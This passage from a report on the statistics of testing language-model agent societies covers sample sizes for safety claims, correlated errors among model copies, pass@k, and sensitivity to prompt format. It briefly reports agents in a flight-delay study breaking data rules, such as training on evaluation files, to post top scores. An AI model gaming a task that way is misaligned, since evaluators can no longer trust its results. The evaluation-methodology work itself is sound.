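The difference arises partly because a player who contributes 1 in the public goods game gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to the makeup of the groups. If half of all users chose the cooperative attitude, about 6 percent of random groups of four would contain only such users, and these groups would do well enough to attract imitators. A random group of 64 would practically never contain only cooperative users.

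These results seem to conflict with the smaller Moran studies, in which aggressive strategies usually lost from a balanced start without noise. But those studies used two-player games, where a player can retaliate against whoever defected. In the larger games, agents see only how many others cooperated in the last round, and retaliating hurts the whole group, including its cooperators. The studies also measured different things. A Moran run without mutation ends at fixation, so its result depends heavily on the starting mix. The later study included continuing mutation and measured how much time the population spends in each state over the long run.

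Playing four times as many games per generation barely changed the attractors. Stronger selection generally left fewer cooperative users, but in the shared-stock game with groups of four it raised total payoffs because more users switched to Gemini. Gemini's strategies did well in small groups even when most users asked for selfish strategies.

### When copies make the same mistake

The remaining assumption is that agents err independently. In the ten-player stag hunt with a 5 percent error rate, the group leaves regime A, in which it hunts stags, when at least four players slip in the same round. If the slips are independent, this happens in 0.103 percent of rounds. If the players are instead ten copies of one model that always slip together, all ten slip in 5 percent of rounds, so the group leaves regime A about 49 times as often.

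Shared mistakes affect the hare-hunting regime (B) even more, because one shared mistake has the same effect as seven independent ones. In the next table, each agent's error rate stays at 5 percent, but the number of its mistakes that all the other agents share varies.

| Share of mistakes common to all ten | Average stay in A | Average stay in B | Share of time in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 972 rounds | 12.2 million rounds | 0.008% |
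| 1 in 100 | 670 rounds | 2,000 rounds | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 175 rounds | 200 rounds | 47% |
| All | 20 rounds | 20 rounds | 50% |

The long-run prediction depends almost entirely on the players making mistakes independently. If one mistake in a hundred is common to all the players, the share of time spent hunting stags rises from almost nothing to a quarter. The border between the two regimes stays between six and seven stag hunters.

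Copies of a model can err independently. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, each agent made its own random draw, and the results matched runs with live models, so independent draws were a good approximation in the naming game. But those agents had different memories. Agents that all read the same ambiguous instruction, or whose provider changes the model overnight, have a common cause of error that the naming game lacks.

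A tester who compares two copies at a time could easily miss this. If the copies err independently, both will be wrong in 0.25 percent of rounds. If all ten copies share 1 in 100 of their mistakes, both will be wrong in 0.30 percent of rounds, and it would take tens of thousands of rounds to tell the two rates apart. The shared mistakes are much easier to detect by watching the whole group, because they make all ten copies fail together about once in 2,000 rounds, which practically never happens if the copies err independently.

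### Borders are easier to predict than rates

Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the attractors, but not how long a real population would take to reach one. That time depends on the copying rule, and under the rule they chose, a user has a 50 percent chance of copying an equally successful peer and a 73 percent chance of copying the most successful possible peer. Payne and Alloui-Cros, who ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic strategies, sped up selection by squaring the ratio of each strategy's score to the average. A strategy that scored 20 percent above the average therefore grew by 44 percent before rounding. Neither rule comes from data on how users switch between AI providers, so nobody can convert generations in these models into real time.

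Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of their main conditions only once. They found that language models almost always survived, and that OpenAI's cooperative agents did badly in hostile surroundings. Single runs can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur.

Evolutionary models are more useful for finding which regimes are possible and roughly where the borders between them lie. Even then, someone has to measure the agents first. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to how opinions spread in groups of 20 to 500 language-model agents. The curve kept the same shape at every group size, but its parameters changed. In larger groups, the pull of the majority was as strong or somewhat stronger, and the agents' own bias tended to be weaker. A curve fitted to groups of 20 would therefore give the right kind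 of tipping point for groups of 500, but possibly in the wrong place.

A share of committed agents below the threshold may also be unsafe, because Passaro and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest share that overturns a convention in at least half of 200 runs. In a network with a threshold of 16 percent, a share of 15 percent could still overturn the convention in many runs. Finding a share that rarely does so requires live runs below the calculated border.

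## How many runs a safety claim needs and how to report them

Ten runs without a failure on the safe side of a calculated border are weak evidence that failures are rare. A system that fails in 10 percent of runs would still produce ten safe runs about a third of the time. The number of runs needed depends on the claim, and a tester can calculate it before starting.

### When no run fails

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all end safely is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. The usual 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which the chance has dropped to 5 percent:

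(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all safe | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 safe runs.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed, and use it to plan trials. In their example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take a second drug to protect their hearing and none loses hearing, the trial supports a rate of hearing loss below 31 percent with 90 percent confidence. They warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

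A system can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half of what a 1 percent limit allows, it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that the system is over the limit, but supporting a 1 percent limit with one failure takes 473 runs instead of 299.

A clean result can also be strong evidence against one failure rate and weak evidence against another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of safe trials shifts the odds between two possible rates. If the rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, 138 safe trials double the odds in favor of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. If it is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, 520 safe trials multiply the odds by only 1.3. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result can double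 the odds only for harms more frequent than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that current test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

In the same framework, a result that includes a failure can still count in a system's favor. A system with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so seeing only one failure raises the odds of the 0.5 percent rate over the 1 percent rate about sevenfold. Kaur's trials are prompts to a single model, but the arithmetic also applies to independent runs of a group of models.

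### When some runs fail

Three of the five Claude societies in the donor game learned to cooperate, which suggests a success rate of 60 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 15 to 95 percent. If the true rate were 15 percent, three or more successes in five runs would happen about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 95 percent, three or fewer would be about as rare. With 30 successes in 50 runs, the interval would be 45 to 74 percent, and with 300 in 500 it would be 56 to 64 percent.

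The common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in ten runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0 percent, although the true rate could be 26 percent. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which presents a benchmark of how reliably agents work with networks, uses other intervals for this reason.

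Comparing two systems usually takes more runs than checking one. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, give the standard formula for two groups of equal size:

*n* = 2*σ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of runs of each system, *σ*² is the variance of the outcome and *d* is the difference to detect. The two *z* values depend on the error rates the test allows. A 5 percent risk of seeing a difference between equal systems gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's *power*, gives *z*₂ = 0.84.

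In the earlier example, system X collapses in 10 percent of runs and system Y in 30 percent. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for X and 0.21 for Y, an average of 0.15. The formula gives 2 × 0.15 × 7.85 / 0.2², or 59 runs of each system. A slightly different version gives 62, so about 60 is a reasonable estimate.

With only five runs of each, Y collapses more often than X 66 percent of the time, the two tie 24 percent of the time, and X looks worse 10 percent of the time. An exact statistical test would detect the difference in only about 2 percent of such comparisons. Smaller differences take far more runs:

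| Failure rates of the two systems | Runs of each system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

These figures apply to one planned comparison. A tester who compares eight equally safe systems in pairs makes 28 comparisons and should expect one or two to look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this across all the pairs, including those a tester might prefer to leave out.

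### Fifty agents that count as nine

Five runs with ten agents each count as five observations, not 50. Counting each agent separately is the same mistake that biologists have long made. A researcher who weighs the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each has ten measurements but has compared only two mice.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, set three conditions for counting units separately. Researchers must assign units to treatments independently and apply the treatments independently, and the units must not influence one another. If a condition fails, the right unit may be one level up. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies and found that only 22 percent replicated the right unit. Agents that talk, trade or share a lake influence one another, so the unit is the run. Parsons and colleagues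 give a similar example: maize plants compete in crowded growth rooms, so researchers can draw conclusions only about rooms.

If the question is how often an individual agent cheats, rather than whether the group collapses, extra agents in a run add some information. How much they add depends on the within-run correlation, which is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run behave identically. The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance:

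design effect = 1 + (agents per run − 1) × within-run correlation

With ten agents per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 agents in five runs then provide about as much information as 50/5.5, or nine, independent agents. Using 100 agents per run would raise that figure only to 9.9, and adding more agents to the five runs could never raise it above ten. Doubling the number of runs, with ten agents in each, would raise it to 18.

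Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. The cheating experiments included 12 networks of 256 agents, a total of 3,072 agents. If the correlation between agents in the same network were 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 220 independent agents.

Treating correlated results as independent makes them look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The paper estimates its own uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its data. It resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. For a group of agents, a tester would resample whole runs.

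### How much single agents vary

Researchers who train agents by reward met this problem years before language-model agents became common. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) traces the lesson to *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018), which showed that variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable, and it became recommended practice to report intervals. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues also showed that researchers did fewer runs as benchmarks needed more computation.

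Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and surrounding software ten times each on 500 real programming problems, 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be luck. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the problem.

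With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each coding agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Coding scores vary this little between runs because each is an average over 500 problems. Telling systems X and Y apart takes 60 runs because each run gives only one result, collapse or no collapse, and the standard deviation is 30 points for X and 46 for Y.

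Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeatedly tested agents on one task, improving a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 across identical runs of a typical pairing. When they compared the averages of three runs each from two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time.

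Keeping the best of three programs, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, so a company that wants one good program may need only three runs. Telling two of these agents apart on the same model would take many more, roughly 40 to 110 runs of each.

Safety behavior also varies between runs. In the October 2026 version of *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different verdicts in different runs. Changing only the seed altered the verdict for fewer requests, 5 to 12 percent at temperature zero and 13 to 24 percent at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority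 verdict on five answers 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

Some of these flips came from the judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical answers. This explains at least 9 of the 81 flips by Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. A second judge also scored two of the models, and their flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent when Larsen counted only answers on which both judges agreed. Larsen tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters, and much larger models may flip more or less often.

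These three studies test single agents, so their figures don't show how much groups vary. A group could vary more because agents react to one another, or less because they correct one another's mistakes.

### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks succeed every time. Two measures address this. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a task succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates count the ways to pick *k* of those runs:

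- pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to pick *k* failures) / (ways to pick any *k* runs)
- pass^*k* = (ways to pick *k* successes) / (ways to pick any *k* runs)

For example, if seven of ten runs succeeded, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes and one contains only failures. So pass^3 is 35/120, or 29 percent, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99 percent. For a benchmark with many tasks, the tester averages each measure over the tasks.

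One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents solved 34.4 percent of problems on a single attempt. Its average chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9 percent, and its average chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) was 15.5 percent. If every problem had had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 only 0.5 percent. The agent must therefore have solved some problems nearly every time, others almost never, and the rest only some of the time.

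A steady average can hide changes from run to run in which tasks an agent solves. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran web-browsing agents three times on 187 shopping tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, a plain agent solved an average of 48 percent of the tasks, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, but it solved 54 percent at least once and 42 percent all three times. The plain agent could also beat an agent with added memory or skills in one run and lose to it in another, so single runs could support opposite conclusions.

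The right measure for safety depends on who gets to retry. A company that operates many copies needs all of them to stay safe, so the relevant measure is pass^*k*, with a safe run counted as a success. For an attacker, who needs a harmful answer only once, it is pass@*k*, with a harmful answer counted as a success. Larsen found that in 69 percent of the cases where a model complied with a request at least once in 20 answers, an attacker who kept asking would need five tries or fewer on average.

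Neither estimate includes its own uncertainty. If all ten runs are safe, the estimated pass^5 is 100 percent. But the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, and then five runs would all be safe only 22 percent of the time.

### When the average describes no run

Averaging over seeds works well when runs vary around one typical result. Lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. About 50 runs of each flight-prediction pairing were enough to show that a larger model did better on average, although comparing one run of each would have put the smaller model ahead 28 percent of the time.

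When runs end in two different regimes, as with the lakes that averaged 75 tons, more runs make the average look more precise but no less misleading. Suppose 72 of 100 lakes end the year with 100 tons of fish and 28 end empty. The average is 72 tons with a standard error of 4.5, so the 95 percent interval is about 63 to 81 tons. With 10,000 runs, the interval would narrow to about 71 to 73 tons, and readers could more easily mistake the result for a stable, fairly full lake.

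The standard error doesn't show the split because it measures uncertainty about the average, not differences between runs. The standard deviation does measure those differences, and here it is 45 tons. That is the largest value possible for stocks between 0 and 100 tons that average 72, and only a split between completely full and completely empty lakes can produce it. But in less extreme cases, a split and a broad spread around the middle can have the same standard deviation, so readers need to see the individual runs.

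Averages can also make the more dangerous system look better. If a second group of fishers always ended the year with 65 tons, its average would be lower than the first group's 72, but none of its lakes would collapse.

In the flight-prediction study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages, which went from 0.0098 to 0.0095. A tester who looked only at the averages would hardly have noticed the violations, even though picking the highest-scoring program would have meant choosing one that broke the rules.

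### What to report

The tester should define failure before the first run. For the lake, this means stating what stock counts as a collapse, in which month the run stops and how to count runs in which the software crashes. These choices can change the result considerably. Averaged over Larsen's four models, 25 percent of requests flipped when partial answers were a separate category, 18 percent when they counted as compliance and 11 percent when they counted as refusals. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted a program as a failed attempt if it could not be scored, because a company that received it would have nothing to use.

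The main result should be the share of runs that ended in each regime, with intervals. A report on the lake might read: "Of 60 twelve-month runs, 17 ended with an empty lake (28 percent, 95 percent interval 17 to 41 percent)." A graph with one line per run would show whether the other lakes were full or slowly emptying when the runs stopped. With several hundred runs, a chart of the final stocks is easier to read and still shows any split between full and empty lakes.

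A report should describe the worst runs separately, with logs if possible, because they show how the system fails. Unusually good runs are worth reading too, as the rule-breaking programs show.

Readers also need to know how hard the tester looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to ask, when a study finds no harm, how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed and for how long. If a monitor catches only 80 percent of failures, 299 runs without an alarm support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.25 percent, not 1 percent. If the monitor always misses one kind of failure, the runs provide no evidence about that kind.

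### When runs are expensive

The cost of repeating a long simulation is sometimes modest, although people often object that it is too high. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid for the donor game, 299 runs would cost about $27 with Gemini 1.5 Flash and about $3,050 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulated town of agents that runs for weeks can cost far more, but there are several ways to get more out of a small budget.

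Shorter runs miss slow failures, such as a lake that empties only in the seventh month. They are better suited to planning the full test, because a short pilot can show roughly how much runs vary and how similar agents in the same run are. A pilot of five runs estimates both poorly, so it is safer to plan for somewhat more variation than it showed.

Sequential stopping saves runs when a system is bad. If the plan is to accept a system only after 299 safe runs, the tester can stop at the first failure. A system that fails 10 percent of the time will fail within ten runs on average, but a safe system still needs all 299.

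Changing the test plan partway through weakens the guarantee. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent should pass only 5 percent of the time. Suppose the tester accepts a system after 299 runs with no failures but, if there is one failure, continues to 473 runs and accepts the system if there are no more. Each rule is valid alone, but together they pass the system 7.6 percent of the time. If the tester instead starts a new 299-run batch after each failed one and reports only a clean batch, the system passes 22 percent of the time within five batches. A plan that checks the results several times has to set a stricter limit for each check in advance.

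Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed to compare two systems. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same faults for each version of a system and looks at the pairs in which only one version caused damage. For systems X and Y, pairing helps most if Y collapses on every seed on which X does. About 40 pairs would then be enough, compared with 60 separate runs of each system. If the seeds have no real influence on the outcome, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs. This is a serious limit for hosted models, because a seed may fix the weather in a simulated town but not what the agents say. Even if it fixes both, two systems that make different choices early on soon face different situations, and later random events no longer affect them in the same way.

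A harder test can make each run more informative. Kaur gives the example of a test that an unsafe system fails 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent. A single run without a failure then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the failure rates were 1 in 1,000 for the unsafe system and 1 in 2,000 for the safe one, it would take about 4,400 runs without a failure to do the same. For the lake, a tester could start with 85 tons instead of 100, so that a smaller slip is enough to cause a collapse. But the tester has to know how often a safe system would fail such a test. If safe and unsafe systems fail it equally often, the result isn't evidence either way. The failure rate under stress also isn't the rate in ordinary use.

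If none of this provides enough evidence, the developer can make a narrower claim. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical limits on the risk from agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It warns that these limits hold only under assumptions the tests don't check, and it states those assumptions next to its results. A developer who can do only five runs and sees no failures can report that failure rates above 45 percent are unlikely for that setup and length of run. If one of the five fails, the developer can still report that the setup can fail.

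## What repeated runs of one setup leave untested

A thousand runs of one setup without a failure support an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate, but only for that setup. A different setup can produce a very different result, even if all runs of the first one agree. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had pairs of small open models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Two copies of Qwen3-8B cooperated in practically every round of all 30 runs of the basic setup. When the prompt also asked them to reason step by step before answering, cooperation fell by 99 percentage points.

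### One persona in three formats

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested how much the presentation of a game can matter when its rules stay the same. In their first case study, two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers ran each condition 30 times with each of four models. Every prompt included a persona, a short description of the player the model should be. This player was strategic, wanted to maximize its long-term payoff and looked for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behavior. The researchers presented the persona as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

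With GPT-5.2, agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose persona. With DeepSeek V3.2, the same change made a difference of about 1 point. In October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a nearly identical gap for GPT-5.2, which cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0 percent with the bulleted one. A thousand runs with only the prose persona would have given a very precise estimate of the 98.2 percent rate but no evidence that switching to bullets would lower it.

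The texts differ in wording. The bulleted version gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the prose version mentions competitiveness in passing. But the table has the same line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with prose, so that line alone doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers also had single agents play against four simple programs: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. The next table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when they replaced the prose persona with one of the other formats. The figures for the programs are averages over all four.

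| Model | Bullets, against programs | Bullets, two copies | Table, against programs | Table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

In tests of single GPT-5.2 agents, the table format had the largest effect, but it hardly mattered when two copies played each other. Interaction increased the effect of bullets for three models and reduced it for the fourth. Tests of single agents are therefore a poor guide to which changes matter in a group.

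Other changes had smaller effects. Labeling the two actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play shifted it by 6 points at most.

### Audits that disagree

The second case study was a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed view on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. For 15 rounds, the agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent, and they saw only their neighbors' posts. Ye and colleagues measured how often agents responded to others with the same view, as people do in an echo chamber. On a network where links between like-minded agents were only slightly more common than chance, 46 percent of GPT-5.2 agents' reposts and replies went to like-minded agents. On two networks with somewhat more such links, the figure was 54 percent. Whether these agents responded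 mostly to their own side therefore depended on the network.

In the same study, doubling the number of posts that agents could see raised the figure from 54 to 57 percent, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, Ye and colleagues used the same model and also ran each condition 30 times, but found that activity had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. Only the October analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. It also paired runs by seed, which can reveal smaller effects. Whatever the reason for the different results, an audit that detects a small effect needs replication as much as the original result does.

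An audit can also measure the wrong thing. In October, the researchers rewrote the agents' profiles from bullets into prose. With prose, GPT-5.2 agents directed 5 percentage points more of their responses at agents with other views, and the pattern of contacts across the network changed. Checking only the kind of action agents chose would have suggested that the format made no difference, because they chose the same kind 99.7 percent of the time.

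Bin Tareaf ran a much broader check, with 9,115 runs of 12 open models in five kinds of game. Changes to what the agents were told or how they worked, such as a selfish persona or a shorter memory, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes only to how the same information was presented did so in 8 of 71. Most format changes may thus be harmless, but swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Each changed setup had only ten runs in the repeated games, so the tests probably missed some moderate effects.

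A failure to find an effect can depend just as much on the setup. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on a name in the basic setup, but always did when given a self-interested persona.

Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, found that simulated opinions shifted with minor changes in wording and even with extra spaces. They argued that without a reference model of how the opinions should change, nobody can know in advance which seemingly trivial edits will matter.

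### Stronger claims need stronger audits

Ye and colleagues hold that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it, and they set different requirements for three levels of claim:

- For an *exploratory* claim, the researcher should at least check that the pattern doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model.
- A *mechanism* claim, about why a pattern occurs, should survive changes to how the simulation describes the agents, stores their memories, organizes their contacts, builds their surroundings and measures the outcome.
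- A *policy* claim needs the most demanding audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast.

At any level, the audit should be stronger if the simulation is more open-ended or if errors would do more harm.

Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of change that researchers could test. Eight affect the design, including the model, the rules of interaction and the population size, and five affect only the presentation, including the format and the order of instructions. Researchers don't have to test them all. Ye and colleagues advise starting with the changes most relevant to the claimed mechanism, trying several alternatives for each, and testing several model families before saying anything about language-model agents in general.

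They also propose an audit card, on which the researcher writes down the claim, the planned changes and what would count as preserving the claim before looking at results. Afterwards, the researcher reports the size of each effect and gives one of four verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is sensitive to implementation, because it fails when the format changes. The echo-chamber claim is limited in scope, because it depends on a real feature of the network. Finding no significant effect isn't enough for a verdict of "robust", since the test may have been too weak.

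Bin Tareaf uses a similar ladder with numerical thresholds. To count as robust, a finding must point in the same direction in at least 80 percent of setups in at least three model families, and it must not reverse when the payoffs change. The only finding that passed was that agents in the naming game form a convention.

Both projects mostly changed one thing at a time. Testing one alternative for each of the 13 kinds of change this way takes 14 setups, including the original, or 420 runs at 30 runs each. Testing every combination would take 8,192 setups and about 246,000 runs. Two changes that are harmless separately could cause a failure together, and an audit of single changes would miss it.

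### What weather and climate scientists vary

Meteorologists have long dealt with systems in which small differences grow. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. A storm forecast is fairly certain if nearly all the runs predict the storm, but not if only ten do. The runs also include small changes to the model's physics, because the equations are approximations too. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* warns that a single forecast can mislead people because it doesn't show this uncertainty.

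Climate scientists use separate kinds of ensemble for separate questions. The IPCC's three main types have rough counterparts in tests of agents:

| What varies | Counterpart for agents | What the differences show |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Repeated runs of one setup | How much chance alone changes the outcome |
| Parameters of one model | Prompt, memory length, number of agents | How much the outcome depends on the tester's choices |
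| The whole model | Language models from several companies | How much the outcome depends on the model |

An ensemble of different models doesn't replace repeated runs. Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations* explains that every member also contains the climate's natural variability, so scientists can't tell how much of the spread comes from differences between the models and how much from chance. They measure natural variability separately, with many runs of one model. The five worlds for which Emergence AI released logs have the same weakness, because each combination of models has only one published run.

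The types can also be combined. The IPCC describes ensembles in which each set of parameters has several runs of its own. A tester of agents can do the same, and a calculation shows what this gains. Suppose the failure rate averages 20 percent over all reasonable setups, with a standard deviation of 10 points between setups. If the tester runs *m* randomly chosen setups *r* times each, the variance of the estimated average is

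0.01/*m* + 0.15/(*mr*)

The first term comes from differences between setups and the second from chance within them, so more runs of the same setup reduce only the second. With a thousand runs of one setup, the standard error is 10 points, nearly all of it from the first term. If the same thousand runs are split into 50 runs of each of 20 setups, it is 2.5 points.

Results from groups of language-model agents are harder to check than weather forecasts. Weather services compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. If it rains on about 20 of the 100 days for which a service gave a 20 percent chance of rain, its ensemble has about the right spread. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* can report that individual members are less accurate on average than the unperturbed forecast because the center has many past forecasts to compare. Nobody has a comparable record for groups of agents,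 and companies replace the models before anyone could build one. Climate projections are a closer parallel, since decades may pass before anyone can check them.

Forecasters also know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so they can choose perturbations of a realistic size. No such measurement exists for prompts. If 3 of 20 reworded prompts cause a collapse, we can infer a 15 percent chance that a customer's prompt will cause one only if the 20 are a fair sample of what customers write.

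### Many short runs or a few long ones

Every test run ends, but a deployed system may continue for months. Whether short runs can predict a long deployment depends on how the risk changes over time.

If the risk of leaving a regime is constant, repeated runs can measure it. The ten stag hunters with a 5 percent error rate leave the better regime with a probability of 0.00103 per round, so a hundred runs of 100 rounds would produce about ten exits, even though about 90 percent of the runs would have none. Dividing the number of exits by the number of rounds spent in the regime gives the rate per round, which can be used to calculate the risk over any period. A single run of 10,000 rounds would be less informative, because after the first exit the hunters would probably stay in the other regime for the rest of the run.

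The next table compares this kind of risk with two that grow.

| Chance of failure in each round | Failures within 100 rounds | Failures within 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Rising steadily: *t* in 500,000 in round *t* | 1% | 63% |
| None for 100 rounds, then 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 59% |

A tester who stops every run after 100 rounds will find the first two systems equally safe. A thousand runs of the second would contain about ten failures, seven or eight of them after round 50, which is only a weak sign that the risk is rising. The third system would never fail in runs this short, however many the tester did.

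Risk could grow as language-model agents fill their memories, adapt to one another, and pass what they have learned to new agents. When a transcript becomes too long, many systems replace the older parts with a summary, which may leave out a rule or a promise. Bjarnason and colleagues left systems that do this out of their study of coding agents. A run that stops before the first summary can't show what happens after it. Bjarnason and colleagues also suggest that results may vary even more on longer tasks because early differences have more time to build up. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) cites Rath's definition of agent drift as a progressive decline in the quality of work, in coordination and in coherence between agents.

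A few long runs can show whether any of this happens. To get more evidence from them, the tester can save the agents' memories at a late stage and start many short runs from there. The short runs estimate the risk at that stage, but only for the few saved histories, so they don't count as independent long runs.

### Advice from an Australian guide

Some official guidance already recommends varied tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for organizations that control all the agents in a system. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, produced it with support from the Australian Government. The guide advises testers to repeat each simulation from the same start to estimate how often it fails. It also suggests rewording the prompts without changing their intent, to see whether the group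 behaves differently.

For rare failures, they prefer deliberately disrupting the system to running it many times under normal conditions. A tester might add a faulty agent, block messages or make a tool fail. They also warn that short tests can miss behavior that appears only after agents have adapted to each other. Testing should therefore continue in stages, from simulations to a limited pilot to full use, although people often supervise a pilot so closely that problems between agents stay hidden.

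Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. If 2 percent of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organization should expect a failure rate of 10 percent. They recommend larger factors for complex settings, but choosing the number is still a matter of judgment. The method needs an adjustment when no run fails, because zero times any factor is zero. Multiplying the upper limit on the failure rate would be safer. After 59 clean runs that limit is 5 percent, and a factor of 5 raises it to 25 percent.

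### Which changes count as small?

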